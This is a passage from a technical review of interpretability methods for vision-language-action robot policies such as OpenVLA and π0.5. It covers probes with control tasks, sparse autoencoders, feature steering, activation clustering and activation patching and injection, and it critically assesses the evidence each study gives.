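| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87% |

Lu and colleagues' filter removes only facts whose value almost never changes, so a constant answer could still score up to about 99% on a fact that remains. They don't report scores for always choosing the more common answer, for probes trained on random labels, or for probes trained on an untrained network. Without these baselines, it is unclear how much of the reported 0.90 accuracy comes from the policy's activations. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite the figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* as a sign that VLAs often encode task information linearly.

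The low scores at hidden state 0 do help a little as a baseline. Any probe can give the more common answer every time by setting its weights to zero and using only the constant $b$, so even the weakest probes should have scored about as well as that. If the later layers scored clearly higher, their activations must contain something related to the facts.

The probe may be picking up only the task and how far the robot has got, which would be enough to predict nearly all the other facts, because most objects start in the same place every time and the robot always carries a bowl to the plate. Holding out whole episodes doesn't rule this out, because the test episodes repeat the same ten tasks.

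The lack of failed episodes is a bigger problem for anyone debugging a robot. In successful episodes, a closed gripper nearly always has a bowl in it, so a probe could score well on `grasped` by detecting only whether the gripper is closed. When the gripper closes on nothing, this probe would predict a grasp, and the timeline would be wrong in the rollout the engineer wants to explain. Similarly, if the soup can was in the basket at the end of every training episode, a probe may predict "in the basket" whenever the gripper opens at the end of the usual path.

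### Whether the probe reads the network or learns the task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for probes that learn the task by themselves. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech. "Cat" might always count as a verb, and "run" always as an adjective. The language model cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

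$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real task barely distinguishes the two, but the larger probe could have memorised almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results are a good argument for linear probes, although the control score of 71.2% shows that they also memorise a good deal.

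Two of Hewitt and Liang's other results bear on Lu and colleagues' experiment. First, linear probes on an untrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below probes on the trained one, so a high score needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network. Second, accuracy can rank layers misleadingly. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut. If robot activations behave similarly, accuracy alone cannot settle whether objects are represented in earlier layers and actions in later ones.

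A robot's frames have no equivalent of a vocabulary, so engineers have to assign the random labels according to whatever shortcut they suspect, which is the time step for a robot that repeats ten tasks. Recent research on language models uses controls of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by working out the position. Its other control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps the labels of whole sequences. On a bracket-matching task, probes trained on the swapped labels stayed at about 24% accuracy, the level predicted by position alone, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

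For LIBERO, an engineer could assign a random label to each combination of task and time step and keep it the same in all episodes. If a probe learned these labels nearly as well as it learned `grasped`, task and time step alone might explain its score on `grasped`.

Some researchers also question selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which also reflects how hard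 the fact is to extract. For an engineer, a control task is probably most useful as a warning. Low selectivity means that a probe's accuracy proves little, but high selectivity does not establish that the probe has found the intended fact.

### Breaking the shortcuts in the simulator

A simulator allows a more direct test, because the engineer can separate facts that normally occur together. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) separates the instructed object from the scene. In each of ten LIBERO scenes, the researchers kept the objects and the robot's starting state fixed and varied only the instruction, which could name any of six targets. Changing "ketchup" to "milk" in the instruction also changed the label to "milk", so a probe could not get the answer from the scene alone. As the title indicates, a fact that a probe can read may still not control what the robot does.

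*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to physical events. The researchers trained a probe on MolmoBot, a VLA that works in simulated houses, to read whether the gripper was touching the target object. The probe scored 91.3% on ordinary rollouts, but touching normally happens at a predictable point in the task, so the probe could have learned only the timing. To test this, the researchers teleported the object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp. The probe still did well above chance, which is better evidence than the 91.3% because a probe that had learned only the timing would have failed.

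They also trained a probe to read the phase of the task (reach, grasp, transport or place), then froze the arm for several actions. During the reach, the decoded phase shifted wrongly towards "grasp" before the arm had arrived. The share of steps in which the policy commanded a closed gripper also rose by 43 percentage points, so the probe was probably reading a wrong estimate inside the policy, which is what an engineer would want to find. The researchers suggest that the policy treats a still arm as a sign that the next phase has begun, because in the demonstrations the arm stops whenever the gripper acts.

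Probes on the same model also recovered positions from the part of the network that receives camera images but no joint readings. In held-out houses, $R^2$ was 0.92 for the hand's position and 0.75 for the target object's. Two separate probes estimated the distance between them better than one did, with a typical error of about 1.3 centimetres for distances below 15 centimetres and 3.6 centimetres for distances from 15 to 70. If the probes for the soup task were equally good, an engineer could detect a five-centimetre error in the basket's position when the hand was close to it, but would have trouble when the hand was across the table.

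The researchers repeated the work on DROID, a dataset of real robot episodes. They had no simulator to supply object positions, so they replaced the distance to the target with the distance to the place where the robot eventually grasped. This substitute works only if the robot grasped the right object. They could still read the hand's position, which the robot measures itself, from all three models they tested, with $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.92.

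### Predicting how the scene will change

The facts discussed so far describe the present. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) asked whether activations also contain information about what will happen next. They argued that finding the current scene in the activations would prove little, because the policy receives the scene as input, so they trained probes to predict a change in the scene.

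They took OpenVLA's embedding of the camera image at time $t$, averaged it over the image patches to get one vector $e_t$, and computed how far this vector would move over the next $K$ time steps:

$$\Delta e_{t \to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

Molinari and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict this difference from the activations at time $t$. They used 400 LIBERO episodes (66,931 time steps), four layers, and values of $K$ from 1 to 30. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on $e_t$ alone. If the baseline probes had done equally well, the later layers would have added nothing useful for the prediction.

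The best probes on activations beat this baseline in all four LIBERO suites and at every value of $K$, usually by more than the statistical uncertainty. Their $R^2$ on test data ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and from 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty steps. Changes over a single step are mostly noise, which may explain the low one-step scores. Middle layers worked best, and small neural networks never did significantly better than linear probes. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA gave much weaker results, which suggests that the information comes from training and not just from the network's structure.

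In 12 of the 16 combinations of suite and $K$, the best probe received both the embedding and the activations. In those cases the activations add information to the embedding, but alone they may not contain more than the embedding does. Molinari and colleagues also shuffled the labels 100 times for each of 123 probes, and no shuffled version matched the real one. The results are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but this test doesn't identify what information the probes use.

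Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model, a representation of how the world moves from one state to the next, but a simpler explanation fits the same results. Most of the change in these scenes comes from the robot's arm and whatever it is carrying. The activations determine the arm's next movement, so they carry information about how the picture will change. They may also show how far the robot has got along a path it has repeated many times. A world model would have to predict the results of actions the policy was not about to take, and the experiment included no such actions. An engineer also cannot read the output directly, because it is a vector of unlabelled numbers. Molinari and colleagues propose splitting it into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder, but they did not train one.

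Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a test with alternative actions. They used OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At 404 moments, they executed 32 different action chunks from the same starting state and recorded where the mugs ended up. Their probe adds two terms:

$$\hat{\psi}_{\text{after}} = \underbrace{w\cdot z}_{\text{value now}} + \underbrace{z^{\top} L\,S(u)}_{\text{change due to the chunk}}$$

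Here $\psi$ is a quantity such as the height of a mug, $z$ is a compressed form of the last layer's activations, $S(u)$ is a list of numbers summarising the chunk $u$, and $L$ is a matrix of weights that the probe learns. On held-out episodes, the first term alone predicted the two mugs' heights after the chunk with $R^2$ values of 0.64 and 0.62. Adding the second term raised these to 0.95 and 0.96. The predicted changes were also more accurate when a chunk's effect could depend on the activations than when it was fixed.

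Jeong and colleagues infer that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. This is closer to a world model than Molinari and colleagues' result, because the policy did not choose most of the chunks itself. But the probe may be doing part of the prediction. If the activations indicate only that the gripper is holding the white mug, and the chunk moves the hand upwards, multiplying the two is enough to predict that the mug will rise. An engineer could still use such a probe to predict what the robot would have done to the soup can with a different movement, as long as they treat the answer as the probe's forecast and not as something the policy had computed.

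## Finding meaningful features without labels

A probe finds only the facts that somebody thought to list. If the soup lands beside the basket because the policy reacts to something nobody listed, such as the shadow of the basket's rim, accurate probes for every listed fact will still miss the cause. Some researchers therefore extract recurring patterns from the network first, then work out what each one means. They describe neurons in words, train sparse autoencoders, or sort activations into clusters. These methods need no labels in advance, but somebody still has to name the patterns and may choose a name that is plausible but wrong.

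### Projecting neurons onto words

Every layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately. Häon, Stocking and colleagues, in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, write its output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $x$ is the network's input vector at one position, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which depends on $x$. The value vector $w_i$ is fixed after training, so an active neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream.

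A language model chooses its output by comparing the final residual stream with an embedding of every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's value vector $w_i$ by the matrix of these same embeddings also gives a score for each token, and the neuron makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. These tokens often have something in common. For one neuron in layer 14 of PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0 and π0.5, they include "mouse", "keyboard" and "clavier", French for keyboard. For another, they are variable names from computer code, and for some neurons they have no visible pattern.

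Häon and colleagues counted a neuron as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They checked ten random neurons per layer in PaliGemma and in π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens, and found patterns about equally often in both. They estimated that training on robot data had shifted fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons to predicting actions. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer, most often in the last. The model therefore seems to compute movements from the first layers onwards, rather than switching from language to control at some depth. Further fine-tuning on DROID mainly changed which action tokens were among the neurons' top tokens and had only a modest effect on ordinary words.

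A neuron for keyboards may be left over from training on web pages and play no part in controlling the robot. To test whether neurons affect movement, the researchers grouped those with similar top tokens, such as words for "slow" or "up", and set all activations in a group to a fixed value $\alpha$ during the run.

They first did this with OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task and setting. They tried groups of 10 and 20 neurons and values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20. The "fast" neurons made the hand move 27.73% further on average than the "slow" neurons, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from negligible to large. "Up" neurons in late layers displaced the hand about twelve times as far as those in early layers.

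The second test used π0-FAST on a UR5, a real robot arm. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 75 demonstrations in which the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at various heights, and on 120 in which it carried a toy seal to a plate at various speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Over ten rollouts per condition, activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and activating "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, but activating "high" and "fast" neurons changed little. Activating random neurons also changed little, which suggests that the words helped to select the right neurons. Adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction worked less well than changing the neurons. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unmodified policy's commands, and the researchers compared these with the commands the modified policy would have given at each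 step. They therefore couldn't tell whether a slowed arm would finish the task.

This appeals to engineers because it needs no extra training data, which is expensive in robotics. Its weakness is that the names come from words rather than behaviour. Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks. The method also needs a vocabulary to project onto. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out that robot actions belong to a control space rather than a language's vocabulary. There are therefore no words to compare with the neurons in π0.5's action expert.

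### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, because a network can represent more things than it has neurons by spreading each one over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo it by learning a dictionary of directions, or features, such that a few of them added together reproduce any given activation. Swann and colleagues used the following version, shown here without the step that normalises the activation $h$:

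$$z=\text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h)),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{C}+\frac{1}{32}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for every feature. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction of length 1 for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds the results to get $\hat h$, a reconstruction of the activation. Training reduces the squared error, which the constant $C$ puts on a standard scale. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains dead features, which have stopped being active on any input, to reconstruct whatever the active features missed.

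This example uses an activation of four numbers, $h=(3,4,1,2)$, a dictionary of four features, and $k=2$. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| D | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5 times A plus 2 times B, or $(3,4,0,2)$, which matches the original except for the third number. The squared error is 1 and the squares of the original numbers add up to 30, so the reconstruction keeps about 97% of that total. An engineer has two active features to interpret instead of four numbers. In the backbone of π0.5, the same step leaves at most 100 active features in place of 2,048 numbers.

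### Movements and memorised episodes

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on eight layers of π0.5, four in the vision-language backbone and four in the action expert, and on five layers of OpenVLA. They ran the policies on recorded demonstrations. In most cases, they averaged the activations over all token positions to get a single vector per time step. Storing the activations for every token at just one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for their sample of 2,000 DROID episodes.

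Each dictionary had up to about 2,000 features, too many to inspect by eye. The researchers therefore calculated four statistics for every feature:

- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Onset count is how often the feature switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Relative run length is how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode.
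- Activation magnitude is its peak value in an episode, again averaged over active episodes.

A "general" feature should switch on briefly at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many different episodes, while a "memorised" feature should appear in a few nearly identical episodes and stay on for most of each. For each dataset, the researchers labelled 30 features from one layer by hand, 15 of each kind, leaving out ambiguous cases. They fitted a logistic regression to these labels and used it to classify the rest.

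| Model | Episodes analysed | Features in the backbone or language model | Classified as memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO, one suite | 9,389 | 99.55% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO, four suites | 7,175 | 97.37% |
| π0.5 | DROID | 6,649 | 89.19% |

The few general features are easy to understand. Feature 1129 in layer 5 of π0.5 becomes active when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it switches on twice when there is one object to move and four times when there are two. Feature 1902 is active while the arm carries the object and grows stronger as the hand nears the goal. Feature 128 is active when the open hand is above the object it is about to grasp. In a DROID episode with eight bottles, feature 158 switched on 16 times, once for each bottle and once for each approach to the plate. Memorised features can be just as easy to understand, although they may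 indicate only that the scene resembles a particular group of demonstrations. In a random sample of 120 features, Swann and colleagues could match 95 to a recognisable event or view.

The percentages in the table probably exaggerate memorisation. For LIBERO, the fitted classifier is

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,\bar o+1.80\,c+0.52\,\bar a-0.36\,\bar\ell)$$

where $\bar o$ is the onset count, $c$ the coverage, $\bar a$ the magnitude and $\bar\ell$ the run length. Feature 1939 is active at the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the task or scene, apparently because the arm is in its home position. With its single onset and low magnitude, it scores about 0.27 and counts as memorised. If it switched on twice per episode, it would score about 0.70. In fact, a feature that switched on exactly once in every LIBERO episode would also count as memorised unless its activation were unusually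 strong. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They give the example of a DROID feature that is active when the robot grasps a lid, whatever the lid looks like. It counts as memorised because few episodes in the dataset involve lids.

They rely more on the comparison between datasets, in which larger and more varied data came with a larger share of general features. This is plausible, but the rows of the table differ in more than data. OpenVLA and π0.5 have different architectures, and LIBERO and DROID have separate classifiers with different weights.

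The evidence on training methods is weaker. Knowledge insulation is a fine-tuning method that protects the vision-language backbone from degradation while the action expert learns to control the robot. On DROID, the median feature's probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and about 0.18 after 30,000 to 90,000 steps. With knowledge insulation it was 0.206. Swann and colleagues call these shifts subtle and want a more rigorous evaluation. If the statistics track generalisation, an engineer could notice during training that a policy was starting to memorise, without running a robot.

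### Adding a feature while the robot runs

To test the features' names, Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 in LIBERO. From the tenth time step on, they added a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at every token position. With feature 128, the one for being above an object, the robot moved over the object and hovered there instead of picking it up. With feature 1902, the one for carrying, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. In the soup task, the robot ran into the basket and pushed it aside. Each feature had the same effect in three tasks.

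These are good results, but Swann and colleagues chose the two features from a much larger set. They also report that many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect when used for steering. They write in their project summary that steering shows that features causally influence behaviour, which is true of these examples but not of features in general.

One of their control experiments shows that a readable feature may have no effect on the robot. They added random features at high strength to each of the eight layers and measured how far the hand moved. Early layers of the action expert had the largest effect, and the last layer of the backbone had none. Jin and colleagues explain that π0.5 discards the final output of its backbone because the action expert uses intermediate results that the model has already stored. Swann and colleagues had trained an SAE on that last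 layer and included its features in their totals. An engineer could find a convincing "basket" feature there, even though it could not have affected the robot.

Other researchers have adopted the four statistics. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) combines them with three other measures to compare VLAs with models that also compute an imagined future. The comparison uses a classifier trained on features checked by hand.

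### Starting from events

Swann and colleagues found features first and then looked for matching events in the video, while Jin and colleagues started from the events. Jin's team reduced the path of the robot's hand in each rollout to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay within a set distance of the original path. These points tend to fall where the movement changes, such as at a grasp or a release. A typical rollout had between four and seven of them.

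The researchers then grouped similar points within each task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. They needed more than the hand's position because a robot may grasp and release at nearly the same place. The events are the groups that appeared in at least half of a task's rollouts.

They scored how well each feature's activation in a short window around each event matched one of three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. A feature that switches on when the gripper closes and stays on would match the step up. They subtracted the average activation first, so that a feature would not score highly just for being strongly active all the time.

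To find out whether these features matter, Jin and colleagues set the top few to zero, one at a time, and counted successes on LIBERO. They did the same with the features most active on average and with randomly chosen ones.

| Part of the policy | No change | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
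| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen by matching them to events mattered more than features that were merely active, and three features accounted for nearly all of the drop in success. Matching made no such difference in π0.5. Removing a single feature from its backbone hardly affected the robot, while removing almost any high-ranking feature from its action expert stopped the robot from working. The researchers interpret the action expert result as broad sensitivity rather than as evidence about particular events. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature chosen for one task reduced success about as much on other tasks. A feature that looks like "release the soup" may therefore belong to a computation that the policy uses for many movements.

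Making smaller changes to features was more informative than removing them. In two bowl-placing tasks, multiplying a single feature of the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 or 7.2 centimetres higher, and every trial still succeeded. But the feature that produced the 6.1-centimetre change came from the random sample. An engineer who had tested only high-ranking features might have taken a similar result as proof that the ranking works.

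Jin and colleagues also tried this on a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand further from the chips named in the instruction. The effects in earlier layers were noisier. The method finds only events that change the hand's path, which limits its use for debugging. If a can slips out of the gripper and the arm carries on as before, the method finds no event to match to a feature.

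### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces. For robots, this measure is a poor guide to whether the SAE has kept the information the policy needs. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, and had the robot attempt its tasks. At layer 16, the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variation, but the robot failed every time. At layer 31, the last, the SAE reproduced 99.5%, and the robot succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified policy. In the same test on π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tried.

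They attribute the difference to how the models output actions. OpenVLA sorts its commands into bins, so a small error can put a value in the wrong bin. The error changes what the robot does next, and later errors add to it. Failed rollouts usually ended with commands close to zero. The arm had stopped, so the camera image stayed the same and the policy kept producing the same commands.

A small reconstruction error can change what the robot does. In the numerical example above, the reconstruction kept 97% of the activation but lost the third number entirely. If the policy used that number to control when the gripper opens, the robot would carry the soup to the basket and never let go. This can happen because squared error weights every direction equally, whether or not the robot's movement depends on it.

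Grant and colleagues found a more drastic case in π0.5. When they averaged the action expert's activations over its 50 token positions before training the SAE, $R^2$ stayed above 0.95, but replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction reduced the policy's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. They explain that averaging removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. If all 50 positions receive the same vector, the layer no longer distinguishes a movement towards a can from one that closes the gripper. $R^2$ does not reflect this loss because the averaging happens before the SAE receives its input.

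Other models reacted differently. The table gives success rates with two kinds of SAE, one that processes each token separately and one that uses the tokens' average. X-VLA is a 1-billion-parameter policy designed to work on different robot bodies.

| Model | Each token separately | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
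| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

Processing tokens separately is the safer choice except on X-VLA, and that exception supports Grant and colleagues' conclusion that engineers should choose the method for each model. They also tried training SAEs so that neighbouring time steps had similar features. This made the features of adjacent steps almost identical, raising their similarity from 0.86 to 0.997. Success dropped on every model, even though $R^2$ remained at 0.94 or higher on four of them.

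How researchers write the result back into the network also matters. The figures above come from replacing the activation with its reconstruction. With a residual write-back, which adds a correction to the original activation instead, the collapse from averaging disappeared on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, according to Grant and colleagues. Of these, only OpenVLA-OFT had collapsed in the comparison above. Jin and colleagues used a write-back of this kind to remove or amplify features:

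$$h'=h+\text{Dec}(z')-\text{Dec}(z)$$

Here Dec is the decoder, $z$ holds the original feature scores and $z'$ holds the edited ones. Whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in $h$, so the robot keeps working. This makes the method good for testing one feature but poor for testing the dictionary, because if the engineer edits nothing, $z'$ equals $z$ and the activation does not change, however bad the SAE is.

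Swann and colleagues could steer π0.5 with SAEs trained on averaged activations because they added a direction to the original activation rather than replacing it. Averaging may also help when describing what is happening at a given moment. Their SAEs for separate tokens, trained on a reduced set of token vectors, were harder to interpret, and the most general features often responded to words like "the" and "and". An engineer can use an SAE trained on averaged activations to label a timeline without assuming that its features capture everything the policy used.

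The effect of removing a single feature also varies between models. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. In the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T, by contrast, at least 40% of the removals in most layers cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. If removing a "basket" feature changes nothing, the policy may still be using the basket's position through other features, and even if removing it stops the robot, the feature may have nothing to do with baskets.

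### Grouping activations into clusters

An SAE needs a lot of training data, and its features change somewhat with the data. Clustering the activations avoids training a second network. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) ran GR00T N1.5 on 24 tasks and recorded activations at 1,000 moments from each. The model's action module turns noise into a movement in four passes, and in each pass some of its layers draw in information from the vision-language backbone. The recorded activations came from those layers and from the backbone's last layer.

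They then used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are close enough to merge. On the raw activations, this produced an average of 15,704 clusters from 24,000 samples, so most clusters must have held only one or two samples. Reducing each activation to 100 numbers before clustering lowered the average to 26 clusters.

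Their main addition deals with the noise in the early passes. They clustered the backbone's output instead of the action module's own activations, and gave more weight to the tokens the action module attended to most. This improved the silhouette score from 0.084 to 0.136. The score measures how well separated the clusters are, from −1 to 1. With the reduction to 100 numbers, the score rose from 0.132 to 0.164 and the average number of clusters fell to about seven.

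A score of 0.164 means that the clusters still overlap a good deal. The weighting may contribute less than the change of input. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its average attention, which lies between 0 and 1, so no token can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Wulff and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from relying on the backbone's output, which carries meaning throughout, instead of on noisy action tokens. If so, the clusters describe the scene and instruction available to the action module more than the movement it is forming.

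They conclude that the clusters separate features of space, time and motion, most clearly from the middle layers onwards. An engineer could use the clusters to find which demonstrations produced activations similar to those in a failed attempt. If an attempt with the basket moved falls into the same cluster as demonstrations with the basket in its usual place, the layer may not be encoding the move. But each activation belongs to only one cluster, whereas an SAE can show that the robot is both carrying something and nearing its goal. Grant and colleagues note that the clustering study did not intervene on the task, so it does not establish that the policy uses these groupings.

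### Who names a feature

In all of these methods, a person or a program has to choose names based on examples. Swann and colleagues looked at the moments when a feature was most active, checked whether the same event occurred in other episodes, and then labelled the feature. Wulff and colleagues automated the labelling. A vision-language model described each of the five samples nearest the centre of a cluster in a sentence, then combined the sentences into one label. Jin and colleagues also used a vision-language model, but only to describe the events, and they acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

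Grant and colleagues started from a list of concepts instead. For each concept, they compared a feature's activation in tasks that involve it with its activation in tasks that do not. They multiplied the standardised difference $d$ by the share of samples in which the feature was among the most active:

$$\text{score}=d\times\text{frequency}$$

This brings some labels back in, since somebody must decide which tasks involve, say, a bowl. It also finds anything else those tasks share. If every task with a bowl is set in the same kitchen, a feature for the kitchen will get a high score for "bowl".

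An automatic check may not catch such a mistake. Wulff and colleagues scored their labels with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A label like "a robot arm moves an object on a table" would match nearly every image in the dataset without explaining why the network grouped these particular ones. The check should test whether the label fits the activations, but it compares the label with the images instead. A better check would use the label to predict which new samples belong to the cluster, and would include similar-looking samples that don't belong.

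*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a feature's name as a hypothesis that needs a controlled experiment. Swann's feature 445, for example, is named "task completion" because it is active when the robot's hand nears the place where the last object belongs. In a task with two objects, it is weaker and responds mostly to the second. It might therefore represent the end of the task, the second location, or just the time elapsed. As a simple first experiment, an engineer could reverse the order of the two objects, or delay the robot halfway, and see which description still holds.

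Looking only at the strongest activations causes another kind of error. One DROID feature responds most strongly to a robot grasping chess pieces in a particular office, and more weakly to chessboards in other places. Someone who saw only the top examples would think the feature was memorised and name it after the office.

Feature names are hardest to check when they may confuse an object with its location. Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature cannot separate the two, because the object and its location always vary together in the training data. For example, when Swann and colleagues added feature 1902, the arm went straight to the basket. This fits the names "carry the object to its goal" and "move to the spot where the basket usually stands" equally well. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to move the basket, add the feature again and see whether the arm goes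 to the basket's new location.

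## Testing whether an internal state causes the behaviour

A network may compute a readable state that no movement depends on. For instance, a backbone may have learned to represent the colour of the tablecloth during pretraining on web images, and the colour may stay readable in every later layer.

Grant and colleagues found a probable case in π0.5 of internal values that help to identify the task but hardly affect the robot's movement. A statistical analysis of the last layer of the action expert distinguished four LIBERO tasks with 71.9% accuracy. They took the 20 of the layer's 1,024 numbers that contributed most to this result and copied them from a run of one task into a run of another. On three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed its original task every time, and on a fourth it did so 67% of the time. When they copied all 1,024 numbers, it failed completely on four of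 the five pairs. However, copying 15 numbers chosen for their influence on the movement made just as little difference as copying the 20, so swaps this small may not show much about what the movement depends on.

### Activation patching

To test whether the movement depends on a state, activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same table with an instruction to pick up the soup and an instruction to pick up the milk. The engineer runs the policy on both and saves the activations. They then run it on the milk input again, but at one layer $\ell$ they replace the activation with the one saved from the soup run. In the notation of *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, slightly adapted, the effect is

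$$\text{effect}(\ell)=M(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{soup}})-M(a_\ell^{\text{milk}})$$

Here $M$ is a single number calculated from the output, such as how far the commanded movement goes towards the soup. A large effect means that the layer carries information the movement depends on. Testing each layer and token position takes a separate pass through the network, so a thorough search requires a lot of computation. Researchers therefore sometimes use attribution patching, an estimate that requires less.

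### Injecting one task into another

One pass through a policy produces only one chunk of movements. To affect a whole rollout, engineers repeat the patch at every time step, which is activation injection. Grant and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Run the policy on task A, with its own scene and instruction, and save the output of the chosen layers at every step.
2. Run it on task B without interference and save the movement.
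3. Start task B again, with B's scene and instruction. At every step, overwrite the chosen layers with what they contained at the same step of task A.
4. Compare the resulting movement with those of task A and task B.

In the main experiments on π0.5, the chosen layers were 16 and 17. Numbering starts at 0, so these are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

The procedure needs two controls. The first runs the policy without any injection. The arm should then carry out task B, and any resemblance to task A is a coincidence or a property of the scenes. The second replaces each injected vector with a random one of the same length. If random vectors also produced task A's movement, the policy would merely be falling back on a familiar movement whenever something disturbed it.

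The study used over 420,000 rollouts on six models, but only about 7,200 were cross-task injections in simulation. One of the models, ACT, is a small policy that controls two-armed robots and takes no instructions. The researchers injected at a point in ACT where doing so left its output identical to the last bit, so its 0% override rate is no evidence either way.

### The override rate

The main measure compares directions. For two commands, the cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At step $t$, let $a_t^{\text{inj}}$ be the command under injection, and let $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ be the commands in the two ordinary runs. Then

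$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^A)-\cos(a_t^{\text{inj}},a_t^B)$$

$$\text{override rate}=P\big(\Delta_t>0 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t|>0.05\big)$$

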